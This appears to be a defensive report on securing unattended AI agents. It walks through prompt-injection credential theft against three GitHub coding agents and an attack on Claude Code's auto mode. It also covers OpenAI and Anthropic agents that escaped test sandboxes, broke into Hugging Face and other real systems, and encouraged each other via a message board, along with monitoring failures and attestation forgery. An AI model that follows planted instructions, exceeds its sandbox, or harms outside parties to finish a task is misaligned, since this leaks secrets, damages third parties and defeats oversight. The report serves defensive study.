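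Cline has removed the issue-sorting agent and stopped using the cache in jobs that publish software. GitHub now confirms the identity of each npm publishing job as it runs, so Cline no longer needs to store a long-lived token that could be stolen. When Cline replaces a credential, it now also tests that the old one has stopped working. Any future agent will get read-only tasks and no shell.

### Three GitHub agents that published their own keys

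On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) carries Guan's account, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits two researchers at Johns Hopkins University with helping. Only the attack on Anthropic's agent used the title of a pull request:

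| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the run | A new pull request | A new issue or a comment | A person assigns an issue to Copilot |
| Where the attacker writes | The pull request's title | The issue's title and comments | A part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display |
| What leaks | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A Gemini API key | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens |
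| How it leaves | A comment on the pull request, and the job's log | A public comment | A file in a new pull request |
| Vendor's response | Blocked one command, added a warning to the documentation and paid $100 | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 | First dismissed the report, then paid $500 and is looking into further restrictions |

The attacker doesn't need a server to receive the data, because the agent posts it on GitHub.

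Anthropic's reviewer put the pull request's title into Claude's prompt unfiltered. Claude could run shell commands on a machine that held the keys as environment variables. In Guan's test, Claude listed the running programs along with their variables, then included the keys in its review as a "security finding". Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity but said the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic's fix blocked the command Guan had used to list programs, but Guan pointed out that another common command reveals the same information. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of banning tools one at a time.

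Copilot had more protection. GitHub removes sensitive variables from the shell that Copilot uses, scans each commit for text that looks like a key, and restricts network access to an allowlist. None of this stopped Guan, because other programs on the same machine still had the keys in their variables, which the shell could read. Encoding the output hid the keys from the scanner, much as it had hidden the employee's address in ShadowLeak. The allowlist has to include GitHub, so Copilot could push the file there in a normal pull request.

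A person starts the Copilot run but sees only a harmless request for debugging help. The rest of the issue is visible only in its source text.

Guan demonstrated the attack on Claude's reviewer in a repository made for the purpose and doesn't say how long any of the flaws had existed. The pull request attack also threatens fewer repositories than you might expect from its severity score. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to jobs that start from an outsider's copy of a repository, so the attack works only where the owners have changed that default. Some owners change it because the reviewer needs its API key to review outsiders' code.

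### Which single change would have broken each chain

In ShadowLeak and in Guan's attacks, the agent read a stranger's text during a run in which it could also access private data and send it somewhere the attacker could read it. Nobody checked what the agent did between reading the text and sending the data. Cline's case differs because the agent's run never contained the release tokens, but it shared a cache with a job that did, so a security review of only the agent's GitHub permissions would have found almost nothing wrong.

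The table tests five precautions, each on its own:

| Change | ShadowLeak | Cline | Guan's GitHub attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take away the agent's shell | No: the agent used its browser | Yes: the agent couldn't have installed the package | Probably, but Copilot needs a shell to do its work |
| Allow only a few trusted hosts | Yes, but a research agent needs the open web | Probably not: the package could come from GitHub | No: the keys left through GitHub |
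| Keep the agent's keys in a proxy outside the machine | No: the attacker wanted the mail | No: the release tokens were in another job | Yes, for the keys |
| Have a person start each run | No: the victim did | Yes, if that person read the title carefully | No for Copilot; probably for the other two |
| Have a person approve whatever leaves | Only if that person distrusted an official-looking address | No: the tampered packages only had to reach the cache | Partly: Claude's reviewer also wrote the keys to a log |

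None of the five would have stopped every attack. An allowlist is little use when the attacker also has access to a permitted site, as in the Cowork leak. In ShadowLeak, a person approving the request would have had to notice that encoded text in a URL contained somebody's home address.

Removing the agent's shell access would have been the easiest change for Cline. An agent that sorts issues needs to read files and use a few GitHub commands, and Khan recommends giving it no more than that. Keeping the cache out of the publishing job would also have protected the tokens, but a stranger could still have run programs in the issue-sorting job and stolen the Anthropic key. Deleting the right token on 9 February would have prevented the only release that reached users, regardless of what the agent had done before.

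A research agent is harder to fix, because people want it to combine their mail with information from the web. The user could split the work into two runs, the first of which would read the mail with browsing turned off. The user would then read its report, write a question that contains nothing private, and give it to a second run with web access and no mailbox. That would have stopped ShadowLeak, but a job that was supposed to run unattended would then need a person partway through. For a scheduled briefing, it's probably better to give up web access.

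Given Cline's experience, the bug sorter's team should also list every place where the agent's run can leave files that another job will use, including shared caches and branches that a build system picks up automatically. If any of those jobs holds a release token, the agent can put that token at risk even without permission to read it.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

The attacks on Cline's setup and on Deep Research worked against models that the vendors have since replaced, and newer models are much harder to mislead. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of figures Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that when an agent used a web browser without extra safeguards, planted instructions succeeded in 80.41% of tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.68% (one test out of 148) with Mythos Preview. Safeguards around the model cut the rate to 7.43% for Opus 4.6 and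 to zero for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic reported further progress over the summer. Digital Applied (2026) cites results for coding agents from Anthropic's June report on Claude Fable 5. With 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that adapted to the model's responses had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (Willison, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for instructions planted in material an agent reads.

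*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, where the hostile text is in the conversation itself, and 97.13% of indirect attacks, where it comes from outside content. About one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded, and these are the attacks that matter for an agent reading email or bug reports. OpenAI's tests differ from Anthropic's, so the figures don't show which company's models are safer.

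An attack success rate of one in 35 is high for a job that runs every night. If a stranger planted one instruction a night for 30 nights, and each had an independent 2.87% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.9713^30, or about 58%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the chance could be far lower if the attacker keeps sending the same failed text, or much higher if the attacker learns from each failure. Radware's researchers had several versions blocked before they found one that worked every time.

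Average success rates also reflect only the attacks that were tested. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August in which Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's auto mode. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who had examined Codex's allowlist, then designed an attack that worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

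Rehberger's attack contained no instruction to do anything harmful. The user asked Claude to summarise a web page that looked like an archive of notebook records. The site blocked Claude's normal request, so Claude tried a command-line tool and received a ZIP file. It unpacked the file and declined to run the unknown program inside. But it then wrote a small script and ran it in the same folder, where the attacker had left a file with the same name as a standard software component. The script loaded the attacker's file instead of the real component.

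Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help much against this, because there were none. Every step the agent took was a reasonable way to deal with an awkward website. A sandbox without keys or private files would still have limited the damage.

The 0.00% result is correct but supports only a narrow conclusion. If all 720 runs had been independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely. But the runs repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeating a scenario reveals little about other attacks. If each scenario counts as one test, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Even that limit applies only to attacks similar to the ones the firm tried, so it doesn't cover Rehberger's, which was not similar.

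Harder tests tend to expose more weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests attacks on models doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Even allowing for PromptArmor's commercial interest, a model that scores perfectly on other benchmarks but fails this one is not immune to planted instructions.

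Some researchers are trying to build the protection into the system around the model. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on an October preprint by James Peters-Gill and colleagues, who studied agents that pass work to one another. Their safeguard, Multi-CaMeL, blocked every attack on one benchmark. On another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with safeguards on each agent separately. That loss would be acceptable for a nightly job that reads strangers' text, if Multi-CaMeL still blocks every attack after someone like Rehberger has tried to break it.

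## OpenAI's 2026 containment failures: agents that left the provider's own test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their sandbox during a test and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing some of the agents and still training others. None was running a customer's scheduled task, and no outsider had misled them. The case matters for unattended tasks because the agents worked for long stretches with nobody watching, and because the network boundary and monitoring that failed were the provider's own.

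### How a package service became a way out

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted on its own network. The agents reached the internet through this service, which could download from it. OpenAI describes these events in a technical report from 26 August.

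The failures began in training, weeks before the test. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, although they were supposed to work separately. On 26 May agents used the service to reach the internet, and a month later they gained administrator control of it. On 4 July they overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through a flaw OpenAI hadn't known about.

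Many of the agents were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. The agents looked for answers and guessed that Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answer but carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

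### What the companies disclosed, and when

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on 20 July and told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

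An update on 28 July disclosed that the agents had used exposed logins for four accounts on four services during the attack, and for a few more in other tests. The unnamed model in the first announcement was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the same day that the attack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

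More incidents became public after the August report. Nolan (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI had confirmed an earlier case, in which its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents by late September. Some affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's statement that no customer data was affected therefore applies only to the Hugging Face incident.

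### How long it lasted and how many agents took part

Press accounts differ on the length of the attack, mostly because they measure different parts of it. Hugging Face wrote that the intruder spread through its systems "over a weekend", which fits 11 and 12 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives 9 to 13 July, based on Hugging Face's later timeline. The earlier start is probably the day agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as their base. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's servers to 11–13 July. But agents had been able to reach the internet, on and off, since 26 May, so OpenAI's boundary failed for about eight weeks.

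The agent counts are rougher. Kahn writes that thousands of agents found a way out of the sandbox and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI's August summary gives no total and attributes the intrusion to two models. This doesn't contradict Kahn, because one model can run as many agents at once. Thousands of agents is plausible given 898 tasks and repeated attempts at each. Hugging Face's figure of more than 17,000, which Forlini gives as 17,600, is a count of actions, most of which failed.

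Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks, but OpenAI wrote on 26 August that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that some other research was resuming only slowly.

### What went unnoticed

| What happened | When it began | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet | 26 May | An OpenAI team, at about the same time | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board or its significance |
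| Agents took control of the package service | 26 June | A security tool flagged related activity on 27 June | Staff on call advised that the test needn't stop, and responders found the takeover on 5 July, after the outage |
| Agents regained internet access | 8 July | Nobody, until an alert about other activity on 19 July | OpenAI began stopping the tests, 11 days after the access began |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, within days | Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |

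The June row is the most worrying. The security tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced the activity to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network, but they then let the test continue. They misjudged what the alert meant, so a better detector would not have helped.

Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July. That attack was separate from the one on Hugging Face, and without it OpenAI might have learned of its role in the Hugging Face attack much later. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

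Hugging Face found the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its staff then asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own servers. A customer who plans to use a hosted model to investigate a suspicious overnight run could have the same problem.

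### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and put high-risk work in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. Technical controls now block that work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached service for specific workflows. OpenAI also uses its own models to look for gaps in these limits.

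By late August, OpenAI required its reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.

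An hour would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face worker to administrator access across several clusters, but it would be far too slow for an agent that emails out a supplier list three minutes into its run. In August OpenAI was also working on a system to end tests automatically if the staff it alerted didn't respond quickly.

### The September recurrence

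The new measures failed in part on 20 September. An agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When the search tools it had been given didn't turn up the answer, it reached a public chatbot through a network service that the sandbox permitted and asked the chatbot for help.

According to 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent got its first outside reply, and a person was investigating three minutes later. These add up to the 15 minutes in Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run but failed, and for a while staff weren't sure whether the run had stopped. Somebody ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. The August rule required a pause within 30 minutes of the alert, so the pause was roughly two hours late.

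OpenAI also found that agents had tried the same route before and that its monitors had rated some of those attempts as less serious than they were. One monitor that looks for this kind of traffic didn't cover the environment.

Detection time had still fallen from 11 days to 12 minutes, and the known harm was slight. This was the second training pause, although Forkast calls it the second sandbox escape in three months. OpenAI had already acknowledged many other incidents, though none that took place after 20 July. It again stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and planned to restart only after it had confirmed the fix and attacked the system to look for other gaps.

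### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's July disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests at an outside company, Irregular. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out of the test environment. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

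In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and which had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. Each run in the four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the shortest were about as long as an overnight task.

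Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was willing to cause harm to finish its task. When researchers edited Mythos 5's record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

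Anthropic then tested which of its safeguards would have caught the first three incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. That result supports Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude's explanations from the auto mode classifier, and is a reason for caution about OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's reasoning along with its actions.

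Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every test. They should also check that each task has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim like "You do not have internet access" may be false.

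OpenAI had a similar accident at Irregular, where a misconfiguration had also left the internet connection open. One of OpenAI's models attacked a real website that had the same name as the test's fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July.

### What carries over to customers' sandboxes

The July agents were much more dangerous than agents running an ordinary scheduled task. Their job was to break into software. To measure their full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the filters that block hacking and reduced the models' tendency to refuse. It had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow.

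OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its products use. Attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, although OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary. It also found that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Scheduled Codex tasks on a laptop normally run without that reviewer, so this finding is less reassuring for them.

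The September incident is harder to dismiss because the agent had an ordinary search task that didn't call for hacking. The agent was still in training, so a released model should behave better. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* describes another internal model, which OpenAI had built to work alone for hours or days. It was told to post results only to Slack, but its benchmark task called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one and posted its code publicly. Earlier models had given up in such situations and gone back to the user.

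A team that schedules its own agents should therefore treat every service the sandbox can reach as part of the network boundary. Codex's older cloud design leaves few such services because it cuts off the network before the agent starts. Companies that run agents on their own servers often add a package service similar to OpenAI's. They should check what that service can reach and whether several runs can write to it.

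Shared storage also lets one run influence another. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated because nobody had asked it to harm a real company. It continued after another agent posted "GO" on their message board. That message worked much like a planted instruction, though no attacker had written it. Some other agents read the board and refused to take part, so the outcome depended on which agent found it.

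The prompt should also give the agent an acceptable way to fail. If the bug sorter can't reach Linear, its instructions should tell it to post that in Slack and stop. Otherwise, a persistent agent may look for the reports somewhere else.

A customer also needs a tested way to stop a run. Exported logs can arrive half an hour late, and in September OpenAI received a warning within minutes but still couldn't end the run promptly. The developer could start the bug sorter manually, cancel it partway through, and check in Linear and Slack that it takes no further action.

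## Keeping the cloud operator out: confidential computing and self-hosted runners

Sandboxes, allowlists and narrow permissions limit the agent but not the company that runs the machine. When the bug sorter works in Anthropic's cloud, Anthropic's computers handle the code, the prompt and the bug reports in readable form, so the customer has to trust Anthropic's staff, security and contract.

A company that can't accept the cloud operator having access to its data could rent a machine whose memory the operator can't read. It could also run the agent's commands on its own machines and use the vendor only for the model. This is simpler, but the vendor still receives much of what the agent reads.

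### What the operator of a server can read

Encryption usually protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a program needs the data in readable form while it works. On a rented server, the hypervisor (the software that runs customers' virtual machines) can read that working memory. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that a prompt filter or sandbox can't prevent this, because the hypervisor has more control over the machine than either of them does.

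Confidential computing uses the processor to encrypt memory, so the hypervisor cannot read the data in it. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations used it in production and 57% were piloting or testing it.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to agents in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. They designed their system, Omega, to defend against an attacker who controls the server's hypervisor, operating system, storage and network. This attacker can read or change unprotected memory, replay old messages and forge new ones. The attacker could be a dishonest operator or somebody who has broken into an honest operator's systems.

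Bodea and colleagues also treat models, tools and other agents as untrusted until Omega has checked their identity, then assume they behave as expected. Omega therefore offers no defence if attackers later take over an approved tool. It also doesn't defend against physical attacks, denial of service, or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing.

### How Omega protects a task

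Omega runs many agents in one encrypted virtual machine, each in its own compartment. It uses SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors that encrypts the machine's memory and tracks who owns each part of it, so the hypervisor can't read the contents or replace them undetected. The agents can reach the network and disk only through a more privileged part of Omega.

The language model runs on a graphics processor (GPU), whose memory SEV-SNP doesn't cover. Omega therefore uses an Nvidia H100 in a confidential mode that protects the model and the prompts on the GPU too. An encrypted channel connects the CPU and GPU, and the GPU rejects requests that arrive any other way.

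Encryption alone wouldn't stop the operator from starting the machine with altered software that copies the data out. The customer can check for this with attestation, which is cryptographic proof of which software is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that this works even though the customer can't inspect the machine. In Omega's design, it works like this:

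1. As the machine starts, the processor computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the first program. Omega then takes a fingerprint of each further component as it loads.
2. The customer sends a random number. The processor returns a report that contains this number and the first fingerprint, signed with a key that only a genuine AMD chip should have. The random number proves that the report is new. Omega adds the other fingerprints and a similar report from the GPU.
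3. The customer compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. If they match, the two sides agree on an encryption key, and only then does the customer send any data.
4. With each result, Omega returns a further report that identifies the agent's code, the model, the policy and the input behind it.

Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that a result with a valid report came from a genuine copy of Omega. The proof assumes that the chips' own attestation works.

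Attestation identifies the agent but doesn't control what it does, so Omega also checks every request the agent makes to a tool or another agent. A policy can list the permitted servers, files and email recipients, limit how often the agent uses a tool, or require the user's confirmation. OpenAI's action constraints similarly restrict workspace agents, but Omega's customers can use attestation to verify that the policy engine is the one they expect.

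Omega also records each model request, tool call and policy decision in an encrypted log. The operator holds the disk, so it could delete the log, but the customer can detect whether it has changed an entry or restored an older version. By contrast, a company that exports logs from ChatGPT has to trust that OpenAI recorded everything.

### What the protection costs

The Omega prototype ran on a server with two AMD EPYC 9654 processors and one H100. It lacked the hardware barrier between compartments, and the researchers tested it without the chain of fingerprints at start-up. They estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03% to the running time. That is plausible, but nobody has yet tested whether the finished barrier stops a hostile agent from reaching its neighbours.

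For the main speed test, agents did tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, such as tracking a shop order. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The researchers compared Omega with three other ways to host the agents:

| Compared with | Omega's time per step | Omega's start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| A container for each agent, without encryption | 36% longer | 3.3 times as long |
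| A virtual machine for each agent, without encryption | 7% longer | 65 times shorter |
| An encrypted virtual machine for each agent | 5–20% shorter | 181 times shorter |

Bodea and colleagues write that Omega performs as well as deployments without this protection. That is roughly true for virtual machines but overstates Omega's performance for containers.

The table excludes attestation time. A full check took about 25 seconds: 15.6 for the model, 8.3 for the platform and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can save most of these results, and the input and output of each task then add about 0.2 seconds. A 25-second delay wouldn't matter to the bug sorter's owner, since the task runs at two in the morning, but a service that starts a new agent for every customer request would need the saved results.

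Sharing one encrypted machine among agents matters more at scale, because AMD's design allows only about 500 encrypted machines per server. The researchers simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using records of about a million requests to Microsoft's cloud. With one encrypted machine per agent, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds. With Omega, that delay was about 20 times shorter.

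### What the policy tests measured

Bodea and colleagues then adapted MCPSecBench, a security benchmark for agents that use tools. They gave the agent fake tools, planted instructions in its context, and counted how often it made the harmful tool call. They tested each kind of attack with 20 user prompts and averaged the results of ten runs with OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B.

| What the planted instruction demanded | Success without a policy | Success with a policy | What the policy did |
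|---|---|---|---|
| Email private data to the attacker | 99.5% | 0% | Allowed only listed resources and recipients |
| Buy the same item twice | 90% | 0% | Allowed one purchase |
| Open a forbidden file | 100% | 0% | Allowed only listed files |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% | Didn't list that tool |
| Add $1,000 to a payment | 100% | 0% if the user refuses | Asked the user to confirm |

The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind, so the zeros show that Omega enforces its rules. A customer still has to think of the right rule in advance. The payment rule also works only if someone is available to notice that $125 has become $1,125.

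None of these attacks came from the operator. The same policy engine would presumably have blocked them just as well on an ordinary server, so a company worried only about planted instructions could use the policies without the special hardware. Omega's protection against the operator depends on the chips and the formal proof.

The attacks also disrupted the agents' legitimate work. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without an attack and 71.2% with one. Turning on the policy raised the rate under attack to 81%, because the model sometimes recovered after the policy refused a call. An attacker who can't steal anything could still make about one task in five fail. The smallest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, reached only 27.3% even with the policy on.

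### How attackers can forge the proof

Attestation can be trusted only if the secrets inside the chip stay secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw, used it to run their own code on the chip's security processor, and exploited missing write protection to recover the secret. An attacker with this secret can forge a valid attestation report for any firmware version, so an operator could spy on the customer's machine while its reports still appeared valid.

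AMD designed the signing keys so that a break in old firmware wouldn't expose the keys for newer versions, but stealing the root secret defeats that design. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and Omega's test server used a later generation of processor. A customer should therefore find out which processor the cloud company uses before relying on its reports.

Another attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access. According to SecurityWeek, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential computing. They could also get keys that help an attacker compromise Nvidia's confidential mode. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, which is normal in this field but leaves a gap here, because the operator is the one party that can always open the server. Confidential computing protects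 well against a remote intruder or a curious administrator, but less well against an operator willing to tamper with its own hardware.

Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved software is any good. Forough and colleagues note that a model poisoned during training still passes the check. The operator can still switch off the machine, and then a nightly job won't run.

For most customers, the bigger obstacle is that the model has to run inside the protected machine. Omega's tests used models that anyone can download. Customers can't download Claude or GPT-6, so they would need Anthropic or OpenAI to provide a protected service. In May 2026, Forough and colleagues found no widely established framework that combined the necessary components for agents in everyday use.

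### Running the tools on the customer's own machines

Anthropic and OpenAI both let customers supply the computer where an agent runs its commands. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* announced self-hosted environments in August 2026. As of November, these environments are in public beta for Team and Enterprise customers and are off by default.

The customer installs a runner, a program that checks Anthropic's servers for work. When the bug sorter is due to run, Anthropic puts the task in a queue. The runner picks it up, copies the repository and starts Claude Code on the customer's machine. The runner initiates all the connections, so the customer doesn't have to allow incoming connections from Anthropic.

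OpenAI's Agents API, a service for companies that build their own agents, divides the work differently. OpenAI's *Architecture* explains that the harness, which runs the agent's loop, stays on OpenAI's servers, while the customer runs only an executor, which carries out commands and returns the results. OpenAI also supports sandboxes from companies such as Modal and Cloudflare, but a customer who rents one lets another company handle the files.

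The table compares where the parts of a task are, as of November 2026 for the two products:

| | Claude Code, self-hosted | OpenAI Agents API, self-hosted | Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the code | Customer's machine | Customer's machine | Encrypted virtual machine |
| Agent's loop | Customer's machine | OpenAI | Encrypted virtual machine |
| Model | Anthropic, or the customer's Amazon or Google cloud account | OpenAI | Confidential GPU |
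| Prompts, replies and command results | Sent to Anthropic | Sent to OpenAI | Hidden from the operator |
| Record of the session | Anthropic stores the transcript | OpenAI maintains the session | Encrypted log |

Whatever Claude reads goes to Anthropic, as with a task on a laptop, and here it also goes into the stored transcript. That presumably includes any password a command prints. Anthropic still receives the whole conversation even when the customer gets the model through Amazon or Google.

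Customers whose agreement with Anthropic rules out data retention can't use these environments, though they are probably among those most interested in keeping their code on their own infrastructure.

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a third arrangement, for companies that build agents on Claude Managed Agents. Much like in OpenAI's arrangement, Claude runs on Anthropic's infrastructure while the tools run on the customer's. Anthropic also lets customers host the whole Managed Agents service, which should keep more of each session with them.

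### The key that the agent can read

A self-hosted machine holds a key to prove to the vendor that it belongs to the customer. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* warns that "agent-generated code can read the environment key", so a planted instruction could get the agent to print the key or send it elsewhere. OpenAI limits the damage by restricting the key to connecting environments. An attacker who also had the session's environment ID, which is in the same sandbox, might still be able to connect a different machine and feed the agent false results.

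The customer's application uses another key, which can start sessions and incur charges for model use. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises keeping this key outside the sandbox, and a team that stores both keys on one machine loses the benefit of separating them.

Stealing the equivalent secret in Claude Code can do more harm. According to Anthropic, anyone who has it can register new runners and pick up any session waiting for that environment. If a team keeps a fixed set of runners, the secret is on every runner, where any session's code can read it. Someone who stole it through the bug sorter could receive a colleague's task and its prompt. Anthropic recommends starting a runner for each task instead. The secret then stays on a separate machine that never runs the agent's code, and each runner gets a single-use credential.

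The customer also takes over protections that Anthropic provides in its own cloud:

- **Network limits.** The customer's firewall has to block unwanted connections, and Anthropic can't verify that it does. Claude can run shell commands without asking, so a missing firewall rule is dangerous.
- **Passwords for other services.** Anthropic doesn't offer network secrets in self-hosted environments, so the customer needs its own credential proxy.
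- **The machine's own login.** A rented cloud server can often fetch credentials for itself from a fixed internal address. The customer has to block that address, or the agent can fetch them too.
- **Access for colleagues.** Anyone in the customer's Claude organisation can send a task to any of its self-hosted environments. If the company connects the environment to Slack through Claude Tag, the default extends this to everyone in the Slack workspace, including people without a Claude account.

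Anthropic's *Security model*, which covers Managed Agents, says that Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's machine image and can't know when a key has leaked. Anthropic recommends its hosted service to most companies, and it is probably the safer choice for a small team.

### A misled agent on a trusted machine

Confidential computing keeps out the operator and other customers on the same server, but neither it nor self-hosting stops an agent from following a planted instruction. If the agent follows an instruction in a bug report to paste private code into a public ticket, and the policy allows comments, Omega will post the comment, and the attestation report will correctly show that the approved agent did it using the approved model.

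Self-hosting can even make such an attack worse. In Anthropic's cloud, the bug sorter runs on a machine that normally can't reach the team's internal servers, but on a runner inside the company network, it may be able to reach the staff database or the system that deploys software. If the team moves the bug sorter there to use an internal bug tracker, the firewall should let the runner reach only that tracker, the code host and Anthropic.

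The bug sorter's team has little reason to do any of this if it already trusts Anthropic with its code. A self-hosted runner would not be enough for a hospital that is not allowed to show patient records to an outside company, because the runner would still send the vendor whatever the agent read. The hospital would do better to run an open model on its own servers, or on a rented confidential machine if its lawyers accept the remaining risk from the operator. The hospital would still need to restrict which records the agent can open and where it can send them.
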